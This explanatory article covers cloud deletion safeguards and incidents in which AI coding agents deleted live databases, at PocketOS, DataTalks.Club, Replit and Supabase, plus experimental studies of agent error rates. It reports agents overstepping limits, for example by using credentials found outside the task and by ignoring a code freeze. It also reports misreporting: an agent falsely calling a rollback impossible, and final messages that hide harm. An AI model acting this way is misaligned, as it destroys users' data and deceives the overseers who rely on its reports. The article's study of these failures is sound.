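# Cloud deletion protection, soft delete and immutable backups as safeguards against AI agent errors

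## What are cloud deletion safeguards, and what do AI agents change?

Cloud deletion safeguards are settings and services that limit the harm when someone deletes data or computing systems held with a cloud provider. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, rent out servers, storage and databases. Some safeguards make the provider refuse the deletion, others delay it, and others keep a protected copy. Engineers designed them to guard against human mistakes, software faults and criminal attacks.

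AI agents are a new source of deletions. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending commands to a cloud provider. Several have deleted live databases by mistake. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reviews three such incidents from 2025 and 2026. In each, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

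### Accounts, resources and calls

A cloud account holds a customer's resources, which are anything the provider runs for that customer, such as virtual servers, disks, databases and buckets (containers for files). The provider attaches permissions and bills to the account. Customers create, change or delete resources through the provider's API, an interface that lets software send commands to the provider.

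People rarely write those commands by hand. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four more convenient routes. An engineer can click through a web console, type commands in a terminal, write a program with the provider's software libraries, or use infrastructure as code. With infrastructure as code, the engineer describes the wanted resources in files, and a tool such as Terraform makes the calls needed to produce them. All four routes use the same API. Deletions are easy to overlook with infrastructure as code because some changes that look like small edits require the tool to destroy a resource and build a new one. For example, this happens when an engineer changes a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from the "standard" to the "spot" type.

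Each call carries a credential, often a token, which is a secret that proves to the provider who is calling and determines what that caller may do. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers tokens that cover a customer's whole account, one workspace, or a single project (Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, April 2026). A token that covers more has a larger blast radius, meaning everything that one mistake with it can damage. Narrow permissions reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?*, permission to use a tool does not show whether anyone can reverse a mistake made with it.

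Calls also differ in what they act on. Management calls create, change or delete whole resources, such as servers and databases, while data calls read or change the contents, such as rows in a table or the text of a file. Engineers say that management calls belong to the control plane and data calls to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* places creating a storage bucket in the control plane, and reading and writing the files in it in the data plane. An agent can destroy a table of customer orders by deleting the server that holds it, or by connecting to the database and emptying the table while the server keeps running. A setting that blocks deletion of the server does not stop the agent from emptying the table.

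### Refuse, delay or preserve

Deletion protection is a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a resource. Anyone who wants to delete the resource must first turn the setting off.

Soft delete hides a deleted resource but lets its owner restore it during a fixed period called the recovery window.

An immutable backup is a copy that the storage system will not let anyone change or delete before its retention period ends. For files, the usual mechanism is object lock, which prevents a stored version from being deleted or overwritten before a set date.

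A recovery account is a separate cloud account that holds backups and cannot be altered with everyday credentials. If someone destroys everything in the main account, those backups remain intact.

| Safeguard | What it does | State of a live database after a delete call |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection | Refuses | Still running |
| Soft delete | Delays | Offline, but the owner can bring it back until the window closes |
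| Immutable backup | Preserves a copy | Gone; the owner rebuilds it from the locked copy |
| Recovery account | Preserves a copy | Gone, perhaps with the backups beside it; the owner rebuilds it from the other account |

A safeguard that refuses a deletion works even if nobody notices the mistake, but one that delays it helps only if someone notices in time. A preserved copy allows more time, until its retention period ends, but the owner has to wait for the restore and loses anything the database recorded after the copy was made. The safeguards therefore work better together than alone. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes soft deletion as the first layer of defence and backups as the second.

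The same engineers warn against treating replication as a backup. A replica is a second live copy that the system keeps in sync with the original. It protects well against a broken disk or a fire in one data centre, but gives no protection against a mistaken deletion, because the system copies the deletion to every replica, probably before anyone notices.

### Recovery point and recovery time

Two measures describe how good a recovery is. The recovery point is the moment the restored data dates from, which determines how much recent data the owner loses. The recovery time is how long the service stays down. Organisations set a target for each, and AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* defines these "objectives" as the largest data loss and the longest interruption the organisation will accept.

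Suppose an online shop copies its database at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., and someone deletes the database at 4 p.m. The newest copy is from noon, so the shop loses four hours of orders. If the restore takes three hours, the shop reopens at 7 p.m. With this schedule, the shop could lose almost six hours of orders at worst. To limit the loss to one hour, it would need to copy its database every hour.

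A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. In April 2022 a faulty script at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, deleted 883 customer sites. Atlassian (2022) reported that no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored. The company had good backups and knew how to restore one site, but it had never built a way to restore hundreds at once, each with several connected products. Its first method took about 70 steps.

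Fresher copies also tend to protect against fewer kinds of failure. Google's engineers give the example of a database that takes 40 minutes to export to files, so a restore can lose up to 40 minutes of data. A full copy of the underlying file system guards against more kinds of failure but takes hours to make, and probably as long to load back. Undoing a soft delete avoids most of this because the resource still exists and nobody has to rebuild it. AWS advises against a recovery plan that costs more than the loss it would prevent, unless there is another reason for it, such as a legal requirement.

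### What the safeguards were built for

According to Google's handbook, a trash folder is the main defence against user errors, and soft deletion is the main defence against developer errors. Soft deletion also helps after an account hijacking, because hijackers commonly delete the owner's data before they start sending spam. In Google's experience, the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code in a codebase they did not know, especially in large batch jobs. Atlassian gives similar reasons for keeping immutable backups: ransomware (malicious software that locks up data and demands payment), hostile insiders or outsiders, software defects and operator error.

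A more familiar protection is the warning dialog, which displays "Are you sure?" and may require the user to type the name of the database. It works because it interrupts a person who can read the name, recognise it and stop. But the dialog is part of the web page, so a program that calls the API bypasses it. Command-line tools often prompt for confirmation too, but many have an option to confirm in advance so that scripts don't hang.

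Railway had this gap until April 2026. Its web dashboard held a deleted volume (a disk) for 48 hours, but a deletion through its API took effect immediately. An agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted a production volume through the API. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay.

Agents have good reason to favour the programmatic routes. Yang and colleagues had early agents create virtual machines on Azure. The agent that used the command line succeeded in every trial and needed 1.6 steps on average, while the agent that used the web console succeeded in a third of trials and needed 46 steps. Both ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so the success rates are well out of date, but a single command can still replace many clicks.

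### How agents differ from people and from scripts

Abdelwahab's post, which Railway published within days of the PocketOS deletion, argues that agents use a cloud platform differently from people. They work faster, take more turns, and their actions are less closely tied to the task they receive. A person who types a delete command knows why, but an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift until deletion seems a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway had an interest in this explanation, since its own API had carried out the deletion without a delay. Still, AWS has published much the same analysis, and some evidence supports parts of it.

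AWS's *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources* (April 2026) warns that an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* adds that an agent can finish an unintended action before a human can step in, and that it may not pause or escalate when something looks odd. A recovery window gives people some time to reverse a deletion they were too late to prevent.

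The number of actions also matters, because even a very low error rate produces errors if there are enough attempts. If one call in every 100,000 caused a mistaken deletion, an engineer who makes 50 calls a day would cause one about every 2,000 working days, while a group of agents that makes 100,000 calls a day would cause one about every day. Agent activity is growing fast on at least one platform. Databricks, a data company, stated in March 2026 that agents create roughly four times as many databases as human users do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on Neon, the company's database service, the agents' share of new databases had risen from 0.1% to 80% in two years. These are a vendor's own counts, and they cover creation, not deletion. But many of the new databases are short-lived test copies, so agents presumably delete many too. Larger providers appear to expect similar growth. *AWS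 CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026) reports that Garman sees agents as the cloud's new customers.

Agents may also use whatever credentials they come across. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole Railway account. According to AWS, developers also commonly let an agent use their own administrator role, whose broad permissions were tolerable only because a person used judgment about what to delete. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models limited database permissions and planted an administrator's credential in a table. The models used the credential in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make a change that their own permissions did not allow. However, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential.

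Errors of interpretation are harder to quantify. AWS gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to delete temporary files and mistakes production data for them. Abdelwahab says people know that "production" (the live system) and "staging" (a rehearsal copy) mean different things even when the API treats them alike, but an agent often does not. He adds, without giving figures, that a person who realises the mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

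The Atlassian script involved no AI, but it had some of the same traits: it was fast, had valid credentials and could not distinguish a sensible target from a disastrous one. It was meant to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites, but the team that requested the work supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The API accepted either kind and gave no warning. The script deleted all 883 sites in 23 minutes, or about 38 a minute. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions followed a standard workflow, and the company began its formal incident response 16 minutes after the script had finished.

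A script's author fixes its steps in advance, and colleagues can read them before anyone runs it. Atlassian's reviewers did so, although they checked which part of the API the script called and not the identifiers it would pass. AWS notes that a reviewer of ordinary software can find every API call in the source code and grant only the permissions those calls need. An agent chooses its calls while it runs, so its code shows which tools it has but not how it will use them. An ordinary script also won't look for a stronger credential when a request is refused, unless someone wrote it to do so.

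Amazon has disputed how much of this is new. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let AI coding tools make changes without oversight. The resulting disruption included a 13-hour outage, according to *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of that report. Amazon blamed user error, saying that a misconfigured role had given too much access and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as very limited, affecting one cost-reporting service in one region.

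The reply explains why the system accepted the command, but not why the tool issued it. AWS's own guidance two months later advised companies to create separate, narrower roles for agents, on the grounds that existing roles rely on human judgment. But if the weakness lies in what the platform will accept, as Amazon argues, then a setting that blocks or delays deletion can protect against mistakes by engineers, scripts and agents, because it acts on the call regardless of who or what sent it.

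## What happened when agents deleted live systems?

In the two best-documented cases of an agent deleting a live system, no setting blocked or delayed the deletion. One agent used a hosting company's API to delete the disk that held a database. The other ran a Terraform command that deleted an entire AWS environment. Both owners got their data back, but neither could have recovered all of it without the provider's help.

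### PocketOS on Railway, April 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the volume at Railway that held the company's database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

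The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services), and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" call with the volume's identifier. The API required no confirmation and did not check whether a running service was using the volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

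PocketOS had safeguards against destructive commands, but they were written instructions. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them, but it did not mention cloud resources.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume (Euronews, 2026). This explanation fits the sequence of events, but agents' accounts of their own mistakes are weak evidence. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran current models through them. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of those the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

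The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. Crane restored it, which got the service running again, but the last three months of reservations and new customers were missing. That Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the database.

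Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

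### Where Crane and Railway differ

Railway published its own account four days after the deletion, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. In it, Abdelwahab accepts the main facts. The token was valid, so the API treated the agent's request as it would a request from any deployment script. The agent had called what he describes as a legacy endpoint, an older route into the API that lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay.

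Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says customers could not restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens already existed, including project tokens that a customer could restrict to one environment. He concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

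Railway is better placed than Crane to know which tokens it offered, and Abdelwahab's account does not flatter the company. But part of Crane's complaint still stands, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. The finer permissions he mentions are for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented this deletion, but a production token, which PocketOS would have needed to manage its live domains, probably would not have.

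They also disagree about why Crane could not use the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that the agent's call destroyed them. Abdelwahab says that the call set off a cascading delete, which also removes whatever depends on the deleted item, and that this made the backups *look* unavailable in the interface. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because Railway's remedy was to delay the deletion of the backups as well, which suggests that the call had deleted them or marked them for deletion rather than merely hidden them.

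Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway restored, but it was presumably one of these, since they are the only copies he describes as stored elsewhere. Crane evidently did not know about them and, after 30 hours without an answer, suspected that Railway might have no means of recovery at the infrastructure level.

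Both sides had something at stake, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. But they agree that one call with a valid token deleted a live volume and that the customer then had no access to a recent backup, which are the points that matter most for safeguards.

### DataTalks.Club on AWS, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev's DataTalks.Club runs online courses. Its AWS platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev published as alexeyondata, gives a timeline of how he lost it.

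Grigorev wanted to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Terraform keeps a state file, which is its record of the resources it manages. It compares this record with the engineer's description to work out what to create, change or destroy. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. On the evening of 26 February, this led to the deletion in five steps:

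1. The agent ran Terraform on the new computer. Without the state file, Terraform treated the environment as empty and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but Terraform had already created some of them. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer. He wanted the agent to use it to tell the duplicates from the originals.
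4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent ran into trouble deleting the duplicates individually and announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. Since Terraform had created the duplicates, this seemed reasonable to Grigorev, and he let it run.

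At about 11 p.m. Terraform destroyed the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers. As with Atlassian's script, the command worked correctly on the wrong list. Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one didn't need to find a stray token, because Grigorev had already given it a way to run commands against his AWS account. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, notes that users can set Claude Code to ask permission before certain actions, but that some let it act more freely to save time.

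AWS took an automated snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. When Grigorev looked for the latest one, he found no snapshots in the console, although the event log still had a record of its creation. He opened a support ticket around midnight, then upgraded to a support plan with a promised one-hour reply, which added about 10% to his cloud costs.

AWS replied in about 40 minutes. The delete request had covered the automated snapshots as well as the database, but the support staff found a snapshot on their side that Grigorev could not see. They tried to restore it during a call with him, then escalated the problem to an internal team. AWS finished restoring the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. It appeared in the console, and Grigorev created a new database from it. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

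Recovery therefore took about a day. The recovery point is less certain. If AWS restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, the platform could have lost up to 21 hours of submissions, but Grigorev does not mention any missing submissions.

While he waited, he began adding safeguards:

- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He points out that someone can still remove it from the command line, so he values it mainly as friction.
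- He created backups that Terraform does not manage, so that another "destroy" command would not include them. Some are in S3, AWS's file storage service, with versioning turned on so that earlier versions survive a deletion.
- He automated a nightly restore test. About an hour after the automated backup, a script builds a new database from it and runs a simple query. It then stops the database but keeps it until the next night, so a recent copy is always ready to start.
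- He moved the state file to S3, where it no longer depends on one laptop.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

Moving the state file addresses the original cause, and the restore test addresses Grigorev's admission that he had never fully tested his backups. But he does not mention keeping any copies in a second AWS account. A credential with full rights over the first account could presumably still delete the database, the standby and the S3 files.

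### Cost Explorer and Kiro, December 2025

The 13-hour AWS outage is harder to reconstruct, because the public evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources and Amazon's replies. It involved Cost Explorer, the cost-reporting service, and Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the event only to mid-December.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newsletter Last Week in AWS describes this as a CloudFormation teardown and replacement. CloudFormation is AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, so the event may have resembled Grigorev's, with a tool deleting a whole group of resources at once.

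Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). In another reply, quoted by Engadget, the company said that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected" and called this an access control problem, not an AI autonomy problem. Amazon said in its published statement that the event had not affected computing, storage or database services, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

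The number of outages is also disputed. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported two in December, both stemming from errors that involved Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

The accounts of the Cost Explorer outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. In these replies, Amazon denies that AI caused the outage, but it does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times's reporting also pointed to permissions. The Decoder notes that the tools reportedly had operator-level access, with no mandatory peer review.

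Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* gives a different version, in which a two-person approval rule existed but Kiro bypassed it by inheriting an engineer's elevated permissions. Adversa AI sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in such stories. Amazon introduced mandatory review afterwards, which fits The Decoder's version better.

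None of these accounts reports data loss. Adversa AI says engineers rebuilt the environment from backups and infrastructure-as-code templates. This is plausible, but Amazon's statement does not describe the recovery. If Adversa AI is right, Amazon needed 13 hours to undo the deletion even though it runs its own cloud and had intact copies.

### Replit and Supabase

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build applications by describing them. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to production systems. Wang and colleagues note that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but the agent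 still held production credentials during the freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to Adversa AI, he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company soon introduced separate databases for development and production.

On 28 July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 reset a live database hosted by Supabase, destroying its contents without deleting the database itself, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The developer had given the agent access to production and asked it to repair the database's schema, which defines the tables and their columns.

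The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages schema changes. Prisma can compare two versions of a schema using a shadow database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma dropped all 22 live tables, as its documentation suggests it would.

Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, a Russian news article, that the losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 sets of comparisons, and the site's users and reviews. Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated folder of schema changes. The tables for blog posts and API keys were missing from that folder, so they disappeared completely. The agent noticed the damage and reported it without being asked.

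Accounts of the recovery differ. Antipov, writing two days after the deletion, says the backups saved only part of the data and the developer had to refill the database and rebuild parts of the site. Adversa AI, writing several days later, says the developer's final update reported everything restored within hours. The developer had combined backups with other sources, including 96 pages that another AI model recovered. Both accounts may be right, since a partial backup can be enough if the rest of the data exists somewhere else. The site was a personal project with little at stake. A business with thousands of orders a day would find it much harder to fill the gaps from web pages.

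Deletion protection would not have stopped these data calls, which came from a tool that was allowed to drop tables.

### The Swedish television deletion

On 14 October 2026, Swedish media reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the original story from the newspaper Aftonbladet. Aftonbladet's sources said the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and that hundreds of days of work were gone. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it did not know of any AI involvement.

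The story spread quickly in English. Part of the Tom's Hardware headline read *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) told the agent story in its body, but the line below its headline gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup.

In *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, Priestley (2026) reported on 19 October that TV4's investigation had found that no AI was involved. A person had deleted the season, and the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could recut the episodes, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

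The broadcaster was investigating its own programme, so the finding is not independent, but it is still better evidence than an anonymous claim that TV4 never confirmed. The case is a reason to be cautious about early reports. As in the other cases, a working backup would have saved the data, here the edited season, no matter who or what deleted it.

### Which incidents become public

Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents against the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after corrections, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted two, including the Swedish case. Outright false stories therefore seem rare in this collection.

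The reports also seldom give the model's version, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or the conversation that led to the mistake. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the cloud versions of the Kiro and DataTalks.Club deletions, which they attribute mainly to missing context. They stress that a failed replication does not show that a report is false.

A larger problem is that people are less likely to report incidents when the safeguards work. When deletion protection blocks an agent's call, the agent gets an error message and the database keeps running. When someone reverses a soft delete, the damage may last only a few minutes. Neither event is very newsworthy, and the owner may not even record it.

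Public incidents can show how a deletion happened and which safeguards were missing, but not how often safeguards succeed. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistaken delete calls in a year, safeguards stop or reverse 950 of them, and the remaining 50 become public. If agents instead made 100 mistaken calls and safeguards stopped only half, the public would still learn of 50 incidents, even though the safeguards' success rate would be 50% rather than 95%.

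The growth in the number of incidents is hard to interpret for similar reasons. For 2025, Wang and colleagues counted 63 incidents that they considered suitable for replication. For the first ten months of 2026, they counted 136. Agents may have made more mistakes, but people also used them more, and journalists had more reason to look for such stories. The researchers warn that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about.

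Serious incidents can stay hidden too. The Cost Explorer outage became widely known only in February 2026, about two months after it happened, when employees spoke to a newspaper. A company may also have reasons to play down the role of AI. Nolan describes internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of later incidents. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

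The chance of recovering deleted data may depend on the type of system. Adversa AI lists nine incidents from June 2025 to July 2026. Three involved hosted systems (Replit, Cost Explorer and Supabase), and in its account all three owners recovered their data. The other six involved files on developers' own computers. Four of those developers recovered nothing, and two recovered only part. Nine cases chosen by a vendor can't give a reliable recovery rate, but the difference makes sense because hosting providers often keep additional copies, while a laptop has only the backups its owner set up.

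### Cases and safeguards

In the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, the providers restored the missing data from copies that the customers could not see or rely on. Railway kept its disaster backups for events such as hardware failures, and took about three days to return the data. AWS found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's console, and its support staff had to escalate the restoration. Until it succeeded, Grigorev had to consider that the records of older courses might be permanently lost. Neither customer could have tested these copies in advance or restored them without the provider.

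The table compares the five agent cases. "Not reported" means that the public accounts do not settle the point.

| Case | Deletion protection | Soft delete | What brought the data back | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | None on the API call | On the dashboard, but not on the API | A copy held by Railway, presumably its offsite disaster backup | About three days |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Off; Grigorev turned it on afterwards | None that the customer could use | A snapshot visible only to AWS | 24 hours |
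| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | No reported data loss; backups and templates restored the service, according to Adversa AI | 13 hours |
| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction to change nothing, which the agent ignored | Not reported | A database rollback | Not reported |
| Supabase, July 2026 | Would not have applied, because the agent emptied the database without deleting it | Not reported | Backups for part of the data, other sources for the rest | Hours, according to Adversa AI |

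## How often do agents delete or change things they should not?

Experiments can measure how often agents make destructive mistakes because, unlike incident reports, they also count the tasks that go well. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task in an isolated test environment, then check whether it damaged anything it should have left alone. Four such studies from 2026 found error rates from 0.2% to more than 60%, depending on the task, the model and the product running the model. All four used tasks chosen to make a mistake possible, so the rates apply only to such tasks and don't show how often agents encounter them in practice.

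### Repeating reported mistakes

Wang and colleagues tested whether the cause blamed in an incident report actually produces the harm. Their method, ROGUE-AI, builds two versions of each incident, one with the blamed hazard and a matched control that is identical except that the hazard is missing. If agents cause the harm far more often in the first version, the hazard is probably responsible rather than some other feature of the task.

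In the rebuild of the Replit deletion, the agent's standing instructions include a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken in a demo application. The preview, test and production versions share one database, as documented in a project file. The automated tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same steps do no damage.

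After each session, a program inspected the database, so the results don't rely on the agent's account of what happened. Agents wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The result varied by model, and GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 additional sessions.

Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds, each with an incident version and a control version, and ran five models three times in each version. In the incident versions, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 18% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. In the controls, no model caused harm in more than 1% of sessions. These figures include leaked data and mistaken payments as well as deletions. The rates were between 17% and 21% for incidents in which the agent had acted on the wrong target, as in the DataTalks.Club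 deletion.

The averages combine very different incidents. All five models caused harm in 18 of the rebuilds, and none did in 51. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. The paper also reports that it reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds. This is not the agents' failure rate, because a rebuild counts if any model caused the harm even once, and the researchers tried older models or corrected the rebuild when the original five did not cause it.

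They also tested two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten of the rebuilds that involve destructive actions, with approval prompts turned off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same rebuild, where the agent reorganises documents kept in Apple's iCloud by copying them and deleting the originals. The files on the computer are only empty placeholders for documents stored online, so the copies are empty too. Both products stopped to ask permission in the Replit rebuild. Neither caused harm in the rebuild of the Terraform deletion, although three sessions per product are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate.

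Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for replication, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and escapes from a restricted environment, with 10 each. The most common cause, in 23 cases, was that the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or file path. In another 21, the agent took a high-impact action that would normally need a person's confirmation or a stricter limit.

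Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Researchers study this attack heavily, and it accounts for 76 of the catalogue's 89 research demonstrations against commercial products. Defences that look for hidden instructions would miss most of the real harm. AI models assigned these labels, but in 66 of the 72 cases a second labelling agreed on whether there was an attacker.

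User complaints also show that destructive mistakes occur in everyday work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 GitHub user reports about AI coding tools and models and confirmed 547 safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss. Like the public incidents, these counts don't show how often failures occur per task.

### Unclear targets

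Some mistakes begin with an instruction that could refer to several things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 types of task in releasing and running software (DevOps), such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release and clearing stored files.

The researchers wrote each task in 32 ways, which gives 2,208 prompts. They varied three things:

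- **The action.** Four levels, from a full statement of what to do to a vague request.
- **The target.** Four levels, from the exact name of a resource to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several.
- **The potential damage.** Two levels, one describing a contained system and the other a shared or live system where a mistake would spread.

The environment and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording. A program compared the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. The study tested three models in three products (five combinations in all) with confirmation prompts turned off.

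Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The abstract reports 55.8% to 67.8%, but the detailed results show that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted.

The comparison between agents depends on whether it counts all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode crossed a boundary in 46.3% of all runs, compared with 27.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. When they acted, both crossed a boundary about 56% of the time. Haiku was safer overall because it acted less often. It asked the user a question in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek asked in 1.7%.

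Unclear targets caused the most errors. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct, and agents touched the wrong object in 9.6%. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% of such runs were fully correct, and agents touched the wrong object in 75.1%. The potential damage described in the instruction had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one.

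Ji and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can do with each kind of wording. An agent that does not know which branch to delete can list the candidates and ask, but many pick a plausible one and continue. A warning that the system is live does not help the agent choose between two branches or suggest an obvious question to ask.

This is plausible, but the test's design exaggerates the contrast. If an instruction fits several objects and only one is correct, an agent that acts can do little better than guess, so a high error rate is almost inevitable. The more informative result is that agents still acted on the vaguest targets in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the combination. The comparison of potential damage is also weaker, because it had only two levels, which differed only in wording. An agent that inspected the environment would have found the same system in both cases.

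Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring and 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the other seven categories. Many infrastructure tasks work through shared settings, so a change meant for one service can affect others. An agent can exceed the scope without deleting data, since some tasks only involve moving a card on a project board or adding a label, and using a broader command than necessary counts as an error.

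### Obstacles and extra tidying

Agents can also cause damage when the task is clear and a safe way to complete it exists. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 purpose-built scenarios, run about 7,500 times using six models in four coding products.

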